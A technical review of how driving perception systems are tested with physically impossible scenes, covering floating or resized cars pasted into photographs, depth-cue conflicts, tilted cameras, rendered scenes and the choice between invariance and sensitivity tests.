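# Testing perception robustness to physically implausible inputs in driving systems

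## Physically implausible inputs and how perception is tested with them

An automated vehicle's perception system turns sensor data into objects, distances and free space. Engineers mostly test it on recordings of real traffic or on simulated traffic that resembles it. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists obtaining realistic and relevant scenarios among the main difficulties of the field. A smaller line of work instead uses scenes that could not exist, such as a car hanging a metre above the road or a van jumping from one lane to another between two video frames.

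Physically implausible images are useful for testing perception because many cues change together in real scenes. When a car drives away from a camera, its image shrinks, the point where its tyres meet the road moves up toward the horizon, and its shadow gets smaller. A model that has learned only one of these cues can still score well on ordinary photographs, and the score cannot be used to tell which one it learned. Some cues are shortcuts, meaning that they predict the right answer in the training data without being what makes the answer right. Editing a scene so that one cue changes while the others stay fixed makes it possible to test whether the model relies on that cue.

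### From the sensors to the brakes

A camera records colour and brightness but does not measure distance directly. A LiDAR scans the surroundings with laser pulses and times their return to produce a point cloud, the set of 3D points where surfaces reflected the pulses. Software uses these data for several tasks. Detection puts a box around each car or pedestrian and assigns it a class and a confidence value. Depth estimation assigns distances, and monocular depth estimation does so from a single camera image. Tracking links the boxes around the same object across successive frames to give its path and speed.

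*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the steps that follow perception in the classic modular design. The perception module passes on objects, drivable areas, positions and velocities. A prediction module forecasts where other road users will be over the next several seconds, a planner picks a trajectory, and a controller converts it into steering, throttle and braking. Such a planner works from the list of objects and has no image to check it against, so it will steer around a listed car even if that car cannot exist.

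Newer systems are trained end to end, from sensor input to driving action, but many still keep intermediate representations such as object queries and occupancy fields (Guan, Liu and colleagues, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one such design, in which an encoder fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data into objects, semantic labels and learned numerical codes, a decoder generates trajectories from them, and a separate onboard layer checks the trajectories. Testers can score objects or distances directly if the system exposes them, but when only a planned path is available, they have to infer from changes in the path whether the system detected the edited object.

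### Six constraints

Physical constraints are relations that real scenes obey. A physically implausible input breaks at least one of them, either in the recording itself or in the 3D scene the recording appears to show.

The psychology paper *Scene Perception* (Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz, 1982) lists five relations that objects normally have to their surroundings, and illustrates a violation of each with a fire hydrant. A floating hydrant violates support. A hydrant that the building behind it seems to pass through violates interposition, now usually called occlusion. A hydrant in a kitchen violates probability, one on top of a mailbox violates position, and one larger than a building violates size. Biederman and colleagues classed support and interposition as physical and the other three as semantic, because those three depend on knowing what the object is. They conceded that the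 distinction is not strict, since birds and balloons can float. For the same reason, a check that flags everything without ground contact would wrongly flag a plastic bag in the wind.

For road tests, probability and position matter less, because a hydrant in a kitchen is odd but physically possible. Video and multiple sensors add relations that a single drawing cannot show. *WorldLens* (2025) gives human judges criteria for rating generated driving video, and these rule out objects that teleport, disappear spontaneously or cover nearer objects. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (Esfahani, Salem and colleagues, 2026) adds shadows and reflections. Together these give six constraints for driving scenes.

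| Constraint | What holds in a real scene | A road example that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Heavy objects rest on the road or on something else | A parked car hangs a metre above the asphalt |
| Size against distance | An object's image shrinks in proportion to its distance | A hatchback at the far end of the street looks as tall as the one just ahead |
| Occlusion | An opaque object hides what lies behind it | A distant lorry covers part of the cyclist in front of it |
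| Light and shadow | Objects block light, and sunlit shadows point away from the sun | A pedestrian's shadow points toward the sun |
| Continuity over time | Objects persist and move along unbroken paths | A motorcycle changes lanes between two frames without crossing the line |
| Agreement between sensors | Sensors aimed at the same solid object give compatible readings | The camera shows a bus where laser pulses travel on to the houses behind |

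Sensor agreement is the loosest of the six because some disagreement is normal. For example, window glass lets much laser light through, while a camera picks up reflections on it.

Size against distance, by contrast, has an exact form. Suppose a camera with focal length $f$, in pixels, looks straight ahead from a height $Y$ above a flat road. A car of true height $H$ appears $h$ pixels tall, and its tyres touch the road $y$ pixels below the horizon. As van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, set out, the distance $Z$ then follows in two ways:

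$$Z = \frac{fH}{h}, \qquad Z = \frac{fY}{y}$$

In a real scene, a car's height in the image and its tyres' position below the horizon imply the same distance from the camera, so $h/y = H/Y$ wherever the car stands. In an invented example, the focal length is 1,000 pixels, the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, and a car 1.5 metres tall is 15 metres away. The car is 100 pixels tall in the image, and its tyres lie 100 pixels below the horizon. If an edit moves the car 50 pixels up the image without resizing it, its height still implies 15 metres, but its tyres imply 30. The image fits an ordinary car floating 0.75 metres above the road and a three-metre-tall car standing on the road twice as far away equally well. Unless a shadow or some other cue shows which interpretation is right, the edit could be a violation of either support or size. Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues (2025) similarly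 warn in *Context in object detection* that the relative sizes of two objects in an image mean little without their depths.

An unaltered recording can still be a physically implausible input. For example, a camera can accurately record a wall in a real street with a picture of a road painted on it, but the 3D scene that the picture suggests, an open road, cannot exist where the wall stands.

### Rare scenes, damaged data and adversarial changes

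Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, define a corner case as an input whose probability under the training data is close to zero. A cow on the motorway therefore stops being a corner case once the training set contains enough examples. Physical implausibility does not depend on the dataset in this way, since a floating car remains impossible however often it appears in training. Schmidt and colleagues also observe that a known object in an unusual place is not a corner case for a model that ignores location. Such a model may well draw a bounding box around a floating car just as it does around a parked one.

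Sensor corruption distorts the measurement of a scene that is still physically possible. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) covers LiDAR loss, missing camera views, simulated fog that removes laser points and simulated snow that adds false ones. The snow is close to a physically implausible input, since a stray point in mid-air has no solid surface behind it. But the street is still ordinary, and the cars and pedestrians that should be detected stay the same, so the tester always knows the correct output.

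Adversarial perturbations are small changes that an attacker computes to make a model's output wrong. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests recent LiDAR detectors against them. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) contrasts this weakness with its opposite, using an oracle, such as a human judge, to decide what counts as a real change. In the familiar attack, the model's answer changes when the oracle sees no real change in the input, while in the opposite failure the answer stays the same when the oracle does see one. Tests with impossible scenes often look for this second failure. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found that making classifiers more robust to small perturbations made them more likely to miss changes that matter. If that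 carries over to driving, a detector made more robust to pixel attacks could do worse on scenes with floating cars.

### The form of a test

Write $x$ for the original input and $e_c$ for an edit that breaks constraint $c$ and leaves everything else alone. The two inputs $x$ and $x' = e_c(x)$ form a counterfactual pair. The model $f$ processes both, and a required response $R$ decides whether the two outputs together are acceptable: $R = 1$ if they are, $R = 0$ if they are not. Software testers call a rule of this kind an oracle as well. Over $N$ pairs the failure rate is

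$$F_R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - R\big(f(x_i), f(x'_i)\big)\right]$$

$R$ comes in two main types. An invariance test requires the output to stay the same after the edit, while a sensitivity test requires it to change in a stated way, for instance by dropping an object. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced a checklist method for testing language software, has counterparts to both. It borrowed the idea from metamorphic testing, where a rule links the outputs for two related inputs. Much of the appeal of both types is that they don't need a human-labelled correct answer.

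The direction of a change in output matters as much as its size. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) points out that a drop in a driving policy's benchmark score does not show whether the policy became more or less cautious. Its tests edit either a pedestrian, which should change the plan, or the lighting, which should not, and record the sign of each change in the plan.

It is hard to edit one object in an image without changing anything else. Esfahani and colleagues render matched scenes from recorded settings, but still warn that composited images can have halos or slight colour changes at the edges, which a model may react to. Generated edits also need checking. *SparseWAM* (2026) used an image editor to remove lead vehicles and insert pedestrians, and discarded or regenerated any pair that failed a check until each category had 400 valid pairs. A model may also fail to recognise the inserted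 object. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) addressed this with an off-the-shelf detector, which found 99.3 percent of the inserted hazards that were visible to the front camera. A simple additional control is to cut the car out and paste it back exactly where it was, so that any change in the output comes from the editing.

### Measures

The acceptance rate is the share of physically impossible objects that the system reports as real, and it depends on what counts as a report. In its detector check, *ReactBench-AD* required a confidence of at least 0.5 and a box whose overlap with the target was at least half the total area the two covered. Lowering the confidence threshold can only raise the acceptance rate or leave it unchanged, so the rate means little unless the threshold is also given.

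For distance, the tester moves one cue and plots the model's estimate $\hat d_i$ against the distance $d_i$ that the cue implies. The slope of the fitted line is

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)(\hat d_i - \bar{\hat d})}{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

where the bars mark averages. A slope near 1 means that the estimate follows the cue, and a slope near 0 that the cue has no linear effect on it. Van Dijk and de Croon worked with relative distances, since nobody had measured the true distance to a car pasted into a photograph.

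A violation score $v_c$ measures how badly an input or output breaks constraint $c$, and it counts as a violation if $v_c$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. For the tyre-and-height relation above, one could use $v = |\ln(hY/yH)|$, which is zero for a consistent scene and about 0.69 for the car that slid up the image. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) scores sensor agreement by computing the radar signature that a predicted vehicle should produce and comparing it with the observed radar points. The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance the points of one set would have to move to match the other. Some scores are based on frequency instead of physics. *SEALECT* (2026), which deals with the placement of ships in maritime scenes, measures the share of placements whose probability, estimated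 from real scenes, is below 0.01. Such a score is easy to compute, but it again fails to distinguish the rare from the impossible.

Any other measure $M$ can be compared by relative change, $100(M_{\text{edited}} - M_{\text{original}})/M_{\text{original}}$. *BLUE* (2026) states this formula for *Fail2Drive* (2026), a simulator benchmark that pairs each altered route with an ordinary one at the same location. The formula is undefined when the original score is zero and unstable when it is close to zero.

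### An invented example

Suppose a detector finds all 200 cars in a set of street photographs. A tester lifts each car off the road, changes nothing else, and runs the detector again. It keeps 180 of the 200 boxes, so the acceptance rate is 90 percent and the relative change in the number of boxes is −10 percent. Suppose also that the detector passes the test if it fails on at most 15 percent of pairs.

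If the rule is "never ignore an obstacle", this is an invariance test, and the detector passes because it fails on only the 20 pairs (10 percent) where the box disappeared. If the rule is "report only what can exist", it is a sensitivity test, and the detector does very badly, failing on the 180 pairs (90 percent) where the box remained. Each pair satisfies exactly one of the rules, so the two failure rates always add up to 100 percent, and no retraining can improve the detector on both tests.

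The 20 missing boxes are also ambiguous. The detector may have rejected a car that cannot exist, or it may have failed to recognise a car in an odd place. People show the second effect. When Biederman and colleagues flashed scenes for 150 milliseconds, their subjects were slower and less accurate at detecting objects that floated. To find out whether people noticed the violation itself, the psychologists asked about it directly in another experiment. Counting boxes does not measure whether the detector registered the violation.

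### Choosing the required response

The choice between the rules depends on the consequences of each error on the road. According to *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), a phantom object can cause unwanted braking, and a missed object can leave the vehicle driving on when it should stop. Misses tend to be worse. In highway simulations for *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the lead vehicle vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3 percent of runs ended in a collision. When the lead vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as new and began braking an average of 0.6 seconds late.

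Phantom objects do their damage more slowly than missed ones. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann et al., 2026) measures both errors in physical units. For a phantom, it multiplies the average braking the phantom would require by how long it persists, which gives the speed lost. One phantom, tracked for 19 seconds about 25 metres ahead, would never have required more than 1.6 m/s² of braking, but the total loss came to 7.2 m/s, or about 26 km/h. For a missed object, the paper uses the peak braking required, which reached 2.4 m/s² for a real vehicle that one system missed for about 16 seconds. A test on single photographs cannot distinguish a phantom that flickers from one that stays, because it does not measure duration.

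*Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) supplies a way to weigh the two. Let $p$ be the probability of a collision, $R_{FN}$ the cost of a miss and $R_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of $R_{FN}\,p$, and raising the alarm costs $R_{FP}(1-p)$. The alarm is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

$$p > \frac{R_{FP}}{R_{FP} + R_{FN}}$$

With the paper's example of a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent.

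In the floating car example, the tester knows that $p$ is zero because nobody can crash into an edited photograph, but the vehicle has only the image. On a real road, an image of a car with air beneath it probably has another explanation, such as a car on a transporter whose dark trailer blends into the asphalt, a car thrown upward in a collision, or a picture on a billboard. If more than one in eleven such sightings would end in a collision unless the vehicle brakes, the tester should require the detector to keep the box.

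The ten-to-one ratio is not universal, though. *Vision Zero* (2019) explains that automatic emergency brakes act abruptly in the last seconds before a crash, so a false alarm is itself dangerous, and that tuning them for very few false alarms causes more misses. In simulated crossing traffic, for example, the emergency monitor in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) commanded braking in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions, about 76 percent, and raised false alarms in 1.12 percent of the harmless trials. Testers have more reason to want impossible objects filtered out when the brake is this abrupt. *Vision Zero* also argues that gentler braking shifts the balance back toward avoiding misses, because a false alarm then does less harm.

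A detector that outputs more than a box can avoid the choice. It could keep the space marked as occupied but attach a low plausibility value, much as the radar method above scores each predicted vehicle during driving. The planner could then slow down gently. The test would require occupancy to stay the same and plausibility to fall. In the invented example, a detector that kept all 200 boxes and flagged 180 of them as implausible would meet both requirements.

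## Cars moved and resized in photographs: what a depth network measures

By 2019 monocular depth networks gave good distance estimates on recorded street scenes, but nobody had worked out which cues they used. Van Dijk and de Croon, of the Technical University of Delft, found out by pasting cars into photographs so that two cues implied different distances, then checking which cue the network's estimate followed.

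### Two routes from pixels to metres

Both distance formulas in the previous section come from similar triangles. Take a camera that looks straight ahead, and a point on the road $Z$ metres in front of it and $Y$ metres below it. The ray from that point to the lens forms a right triangle with sides $Y$ and $Z$. Behind the lens the same ray forms a small triangle of the same shape, with sides $y$ and $f$ in pixels. The ratios must match:

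$$\frac{y}{f} = \frac{Y}{Z} \quad\Rightarrow\quad Z = \frac{fY}{y}$$

If a car of height $H$ stands at that point, its roof is $Y - H$ below the camera and appears $f(Y-H)/Z$ pixels below the horizon. Subtracting this from $fY/Z$ gives the car's height in the image, $h = fH/Z$, which rearranges to the second formula, $Z = fH/h$.

Estimating distance from either an object's size or its position on the ground requires one length in metres. To use size, a network has to recognise the object and have learned roughly how tall such objects are. To use position on the ground, it needs the camera's height, which stays nearly constant when the camera is bolted to a vehicle. The ground method also works for unfamiliar objects, but it assumes that the object touches the road, the road is flat and the horizon's position in the image is known. When the camera tilts, the horizon moves to another row $y_h$,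 and the formula becomes $Z = fY/(y - y_h)$.

KITTI, a widely used set of street recordings made from a car in Karlsruhe, has a focal length of about 721 pixels and a camera about 1.65 metres above the road. Suppose a car 1.5 metres tall meets the road 60 pixels below the horizon. The ground route gives

$$Z = \frac{721 \times 1.65}{60} \approx 19.8 \text{ m}$$

At that distance the car is about 54.5 pixels tall, so the size estimate is also 19.8 metres. As in the previous section's example, we can slide the car up the image without shrinking it. When its tyres are 30 pixels below the horizon, the ground estimate rises to 39.7 metres, but the size estimate stays at 19.8. If the network then estimates about 40 metres, it is relying on the car's position, and if it estimates about 20, it is relying on the car's size.

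### The pasted cars

The first version of the study, from May 2019, tested one network, MonoDepth. The version that van Dijk and de Croon presented at the ICCV computer vision conference later that year added SfMLearner, Semodepth and LKVOLearner. MonoDepth learned from stereo image pairs, SfMLearner and LKVOLearner from video, and Semodepth partly from measured depths.

People judge distance from many cues besides size and position, including texture, haze and the convergence of parallel lines. Van Dijk and de Croon expected size and position to dominate in KITTI, because its images are too coarse for fine texture and its distances too short for haze. Other cues, such as occlusion, show which objects are nearer but not how far away they are.

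They cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI images and labelled each with its place relative to the camera, for example one lane to the left and facing it. They also labelled empty places in the test images, so that each cut-out went only where a car seen from that angle could stand. A cut-out at its original size and position had a relative distance of 1.0. They then increased the relative distance $Z'/Z$ to 3.0 in steps of 0.1, using

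$$s = \frac{Z}{Z'}, \qquad y' = y_h + (y - y_h)\frac{Z}{Z'}$$

where $s$ is the scaling of the cut-out and $y'$ the new row of its ground contact. Applying both changes gives an ordinary receding car, and applying only one gives a conflict. The table shows the three sets, with the car from the worked example at a relative distance of 2.0.

| Set | Height in the image | Tyres below the horizon | Effect on estimated distance |
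|---|---|---|---|
| Position and size | 27 px | 30 px | Rises about as it should, though LKVOLearner overestimates |
| Position only | 54.5 px | 30 px | Still rises, with larger errors |
| Size only | 27 px | 60 px | None |

The car that was resized but not moved could be a model 75 centimetres tall, standing on the road 20 metres away. If it is full-sized, it must be 40 metres away with its tyres 1.65 metres below the road surface.

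To score an image, the researchers averaged the estimated depth over a flat patch on the front or rear of the car. Averaging over the whole car would have been a poor choice because a network might use apparent size to estimate the car's length even if it ignored size when estimating distance.

The set with both changes served as a control. Three of the four networks estimated its distances roughly correctly, so pasting alone did not ruin their estimates. When only position changed, MonoDepth, SfMLearner and LKVOLearner placed the cars somewhat too far away and Semodepth placed them too near. MonoDepth's estimates also became more scattered, which suggests that size still had some influence. But shrinking a car to a third of its size while its tyres stayed in place did not change any network's distance estimate, so the slope $\beta$ from the previous section was about zero for size.

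Position can still be a useful cue on KITTI. If a network mistook a van 1.9 metres tall for a car 1.5 metres tall, estimating distance from its apparent size would put it 21 percent too near, while estimating distance from where it meets the ground in the image would be unaffected. Van Dijk and de Croon suggested that the networks' preference for position may come from too little variation in the training images or from the way convolutional networks handle shifts and changes of scale, but their experiment did not separate the two. Because four differently trained networks agreed, a single training method is unlikely to be the cause.

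### A tilted camera

A network's reliance on position matters more when the camera tilts, because the whole scene then moves up or down in the image. The network can correct for this by locating the horizon, or it can treat the horizon's position as fixed.

To find out which MonoDepth did, van Dijk and de Croon fitted a line to the road in its depth map and extended it to infinite distance to find the horizon its estimates implied. They compared this with the true horizon, taken from KITTI's LiDAR data. Over 1,892 images, the slope of the implied horizon against the true one was 0.60, where 1 would mean full correction, and the correlation was 0.50.

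The true horizon in these images moved by only about 10 pixels either way, and the LiDAR reference could have errors. Van Dijk and de Croon therefore ran a second test, cropping each image at seven heights, from 30 pixels above the centre to 30 below, to imitate a tilt of two to three degrees. They reported a slope of 0.71 for MonoDepth in the first version, and the correlation rose to 0.92. The other three networks also underestimated the shift, and the estimated distances to obstacles changed with it. When the crops were rotated by up to ten degrees, the road surface in the depth map also tilted less than the image did.

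In the worked example, a one-degree dip of the camera moves the image up by about 12.6 pixels. A network that corrects 71 percent of this leaves 3.7 pixels uncorrected, so it places tyres that should be 30 pixels below the horizon only 26.3 pixels below it. The estimated distance rises from 39.7 to about 45 metres. A car's nose dips when it brakes, so the obstacle would seem farther away just as the driver or the software was trying to stop for it. These figures are calculated, and van Dijk and de Croon did not measure errors during braking.

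### A fridge, a dog and a dark edge

A network that judges distance by where an object touches the ground doesn't need to recognize the object, so it should be able to handle anything standing on the road. Van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog, neither of which appeared in the training images, into road photographs. MonoDepth's depth map showed flat road where they stood.

The researchers first checked whether colour or texture was responsible, by altering whole KITTI images and measuring MonoDepth's accuracy again.

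| Images | Mean relative error | Root-mean-square error | Pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.124 | 6.13 m | 84.1% |
| Greyscale | 0.130 | 6.35 m | 83.1% |
| False colours, original brightness | 0.128 | 6.36 m | 81.6% |
| Objects in unrealistic flat colours | 0.192 | 8.53 m | 71.4% |
| Objects in the average colour of their class | 0.244 | 9.39 m | 69.1% |

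Changing the colours hardly affected MonoDepth's depth estimates as long as the pattern of light and dark survived. Flat colours made the estimates much worse, and realistic flat colours made them worse than unrealistic ones did, so the network evidently relied on contrasts in brightness.

Familiar shapes were not necessary either. MonoDepth detected black triangles pasted onto the road and placed them according to their lowest point. A dark shape painted on the asphalt might have a similar effect. MonoDepth also detected a car whose interior the researchers had erased, leaving only the outline. When they erased the bottom edge, the sides of the car appeared as two separate thin objects.

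In the first version of their paper, van Dijk and de Croon concluded that an obstacle needed a strong edge where it met the ground. For the conference version, they varied the thickness and brightness of the bottom edge over 60 backgrounds. A black edge at least 13 pixels thick kept the average distance error, relative to a realistic filled shape, below 10 percent. A white edge did not work, although it contrasted with the road about as strongly. MonoDepth therefore relied mainly on the edge being dark, and nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow beneath it.

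Adding a black shadow under the fridge and the dog made MonoDepth detect both, although the detected fridge ended at the gap between its two doors. The shadow is therefore a shortcut, since a solid obstacle may not have one. Missing an obstacle is more dangerous than misjudging its distance, because a planner cannot brake for something that the depth map shows as road. TU Delft's announcement of the work, *How deep neural networks see distances in a single image*, also warned that networks could completely miss objects with too little contrast.

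### Kangaroos and hills

The ground formula also predicts how wrong the estimate will be when an object leaves the road. If its lowest point is $b$ metres above the road, that point is only $Y - b$ below the camera and appears at $y = f(Y-b)/Z$. A system that assumes ground contact then calculates

$$\hat Z = \frac{fY}{y} = Z\,\frac{Y}{Y-b}$$

With the KITTI camera, an animal 20 metres away and half a metre off the ground seems to be 28.7 metres away. The estimate grows without limit as the animal's height off the ground, $b$, approaches the height of the camera.

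Volvo appears to have had this problem in Australia. In June 2017 the BBC's *Volvo's driverless cars 'confused' by kangaroos* reported on the S90 and XC90's Large Animal Detection system, which monitored the road for deer, elk and caribou. David Pickett, Volvo's technical manager in Australia, had told the broadcaster ABC that a kangaroo looked farther away in mid-air and closer when it landed. Dumas (2017), in *Volvo discovers that kangaroos confuse their self-driving car*, attributed this to the system's use of the ground as a reference point. According to The Drive, the animal seemed to approach and retreat rapidly, which would distort estimates of both its speed and its distance.

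The pattern fits the formula, but the case is weaker evidence than the Delft experiment because it rests on a manager's remarks, and the reports neither give the error in metres nor describe the algorithm. Kangaroos caused a second difficulty because they have distinctly different shapes when sitting, standing and moving, as Pickett explained in a report by Trevor Mogg of Digital Trends. Australian drivers meet kangaroos often, and a motorists' association quoted by the BBC said the animals are involved in 80 percent of the country's animal collisions.

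The flat-ground assumption can fail on hills even when every car is on the road. If the road has risen by 30 centimetres where a car stands 30 metres ahead, the same formula gives 36.7 metres. Van Dijk and de Croon's 2019 tests with pasted cars cannot show how often errors like this would matter in traffic. The tests used single images, while a vehicle usually has a series of frames and may have radar or LiDAR to correct a bad estimate. Measuring how often the error survives would require recordings of crests, speed bumps and hard braking with measured distances.

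### Does the result hold for newer models?

Nobody appears to have repeated the size-only and position-only edits on current depth networks, so it is unknown whether they still ignore size. Their training data gives reason to expect a change. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from convolutional networks trained on one dataset to large models, often transformer-based, trained on mixed collections of up to tens of millions of images. These images come from cameras at many different heights and angles, so the image row of an object's lower edge no longer determines its distance.

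In the closest repeat of this experiment, *Exploring Geometric Consistency for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Lian, Ye and colleagues, 2021) tested M3D-RPN and CenterNet, two older networks with a different task, which is to draw a 3D box around each car in a single image. The researchers pasted cars into KITTI scenes with the same three kinds of change. Both cues altered the estimated distance, and size had the stronger effect. These detectors were also trained on KITTI, so the dataset alone cannot explain why the 2019 networks ignored size. The difference could plausibly come from the training task, because a 3D box detector has to learn the dimensions of cars and can then use them to judge distance.

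Lian and colleagues also built the physical rule into the training data. For each pasted car they chose a distance, calculated the matching size and ground contact from the two formulas, and discarded placements where these disagreed. These placements, together with consistent versions of scaling, cropping and camera movement, raised CenterNet's average precision, a detection score out of 100, from 20.2 to 24.5 on the easy KITTI cars. When they trained it on KITTI and tested it on nuScenes, a dataset with different cameras, the score rose from 10.2 to 19.4. The second gain matters more here because a fixed camera had made the position cue so dependable.

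Other recent experiments change the camera instead of the objects. Noor and Arifin (2026), in *Zoom In, Scale Out*, cropped photographs and enlarged the crops to full size, which is equivalent to using a longer lens from the same spot. The true distances stay the same, so this is an invariance test. They modelled the estimated distance as proportional to $s^{-\alpha}$, where $s$ is the zoom factor. An $\alpha$ of 0 is correct, and an $\alpha$ of 1 means that doubling the zoom halves the estimated distance. The small version of Depth Anything V2, a widely used depth model, had $\alpha = 0.95$ over 800 indoor and outdoor images. Three models that also estimate the focal length did better, at 0.31 to 0.36.

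Noor and Arifin attribute the error to apparent size, but their test cannot separate size from position for cars on a road. A twofold zoom centred on the horizon makes the car in the worked example 109 pixels tall and puts its tyres 120 pixels below the horizon. If the network does not account for the longer focal length, both formulas give 9.9 metres. The test does show that knowing the camera's focal length matters. When Noor and Arifin gave Depth Pro, one of those three models, the true focal length, its $\alpha$ fell to about zero.

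*What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that familiar objects help current models judge scale. It evaluated 11 recent models on indoor recordings in which a robot arm carried a camera along the same path twice, once past a table with objects on it and once past the empty table. In 371 matched pairs, the objects reduced the average error in overall scale for 10 of the 11 models. The share of images with severely wrong distances fell from 49 to 30 percent. Jiang and colleagues note that the objects also added texture and structure, so their familiar size may not explain all of the improvement. The results may also not apply to roads, where the scene is much larger and the horizon is visible.

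Some tests that sound relevant measure something else. Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, changed rendered scenes in 12 ways and found that nine depth models were more robust to moved or resized objects than to camera rotation or changes of focal length. But before scoring each prediction, they rescaled and shifted it to fit the object's true depths, which removes the kind of error that a pasted car produces. *DepthCues* (2024) uses separate tasks to test whether large vision models encode each of six cues, including size and height in the image, but it does not test what happens when cues conflict. Results for one current model also may not apply to another. Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *One Scene, Two Depths*, found that leading models differ in whether they estimate the distance to a pane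 of glass or to the scene behind it.

The most direct recent test of conflicting depth cues uses vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked 11 of these models which of two objects was closer. They rendered rooms and set depth, apparent size and height in the image independently, so an object could hang in the air. When size and height both agreed with the true depth, Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly 94.4 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 50.2 percent when the closer object looked smaller, and to 42.8 percent, below chance, when the closer object was higher in the image. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B scored 7.4 percent when the closer object was higher.

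Position had a stronger effect than size in eight of the 11 models, similar to the 2019 result, though size clearly mattered too. Patterns in ordinary photographs may partly explain the difference. In the indoor pictures that Zou and Marttinen examined, the lower of two objects was closer in 76.3 percent of pairs with a clear difference in vertical position, while the larger was closer in only 58.1 percent of pairs with a clear difference in size. The researchers caution that this does not establish the cause.

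They also trained a simple classifier to read the depth order from Qwen's internal representation of the two objects. On the rendered scenes where the closer object was higher, the classifier was right 99.0 percent of the time, compared with 42.8 percent for the model's own answers. Strengthening that internal signal raised the model's accuracy to 71.4 percent without retraining. A model can therefore fail a conflict test even though its internal representation contains the information needed to pass. The 2019 experiment measured only the output depth maps, so it doesn't show whether those networks also encoded the cars' size without using it.

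## Floating objects and missing shadows in rendered scenes

A car pasted into a photograph keeps the lighting of the scene it came from, and the cut can leave traces at its edges. A renderer, which computes an image from a description of a 3D scene, gives the tester more control. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, write such a description as

$$\phi = \{V, T, B, C, L\}$$

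where $V$ holds the corner points of the 3D models, $T$ their surface textures, $B$ the background, $C$ the camera and $L$ the lights. The image is $R(\phi)$, and a counterfactual pair is two renders whose descriptions differ in one respect.

A tester can lift a car by a metre by adding a metre to the height of every corner point in its model and rendering the scene again. The renderer recalculates the shadow, which separates from the tyres as a real shadow would, so the new image violates only the constraint that objects need something to hold them up. The tester can violate only the light-and-shadow constraint by leaving the car on the road and deleting its shadow. Nobody has to label the images by hand, because the software already has a record of which pixels show the car and what changed.

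Researchers have used such scenes to test whether a model can name an object correctly in an impossible setting (recognition) and whether it notices that the setting is impossible (diagnosis). The two abilities are easy to confuse, but recognition calls for an invariance test and diagnosis for a sensitivity test. *PhysMRV* (2026) makes the same distinction for video, where a model can identify every object and still miss a violation of a physical law.

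### Recognising objects in odd places

Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, ran an early recognition experiment in VirtualHome, a simulator of furnished apartments. They rendered more than 15,000 images of household objects from 36 classes under six conditions:

| Condition | What the image shows |
|---|---|
| Normal | The object where it usually belongs |
| Gravity | The same object lifted into the air |
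| Co-occurrence | The object among unusual neighbours |
| Co-occurrence and gravity | Both changes together |
| Size | The object enlarged, everything else unchanged |
| No context | The object with its surroundings removed |

The camera stood 1.5 metres from the object and viewed it from up to nine directions. It kept the same position in most conditions, but for floating objects the researchers changed its angle to keep the object centred. This also shifted the background slightly, so the images in each gravity pair differ in background as well as in whether the object is supported.

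Volunteers recruited online named the target object less accurately when its surroundings were inconsistent with it, even in the size condition, where the target was larger and should have been easier to see. The paper plots these accuracies as bars but doesn't give exact values for the separate conditions. It also reports small and large targets separately, because context matters more when the object covers little of the image.

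Bomatter and colleagues then built CRTNet, a model that makes one prediction from the cropped object and another from the object with its surroundings. It then takes a weighted combination of the two. The surroundings help when the object is blurred or small, and the object-only prediction can reduce errors when the surroundings are misleading. According to *When Pigs Fly*, CRTNet reached human-level accuracy and was more robust to out-of-context objects than existing models, including the detector Faster R-CNN.

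The models in the main comparison had learned from photographs, so all the renders were unfamiliar to them, including those of normal scenes. When Bomatter and colleagues instead trained CRTNet on renders of normal scenes, it named 80 percent of the normal test objects correctly. Some errors on floating objects may therefore come from the rendering style, so a tester who finds low accuracy on them needs to compare it with accuracy on normal renders.

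Alcorn and colleagues had earlier tested recognition of objects more relevant to driving, rendering 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, 20 of them vehicles, against a plain background. The image classifier Inception-v3 correctly classified 83.2 percent of the usual views. When position and orientation were random, its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09 percent. That figure reflects distance as well as orientation, because some of the random positions were far from the camera and the correct answers were concentrated near it. But rotating a correctly classified object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees could cause an error. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different images, also failed on 75.5 percent of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified.

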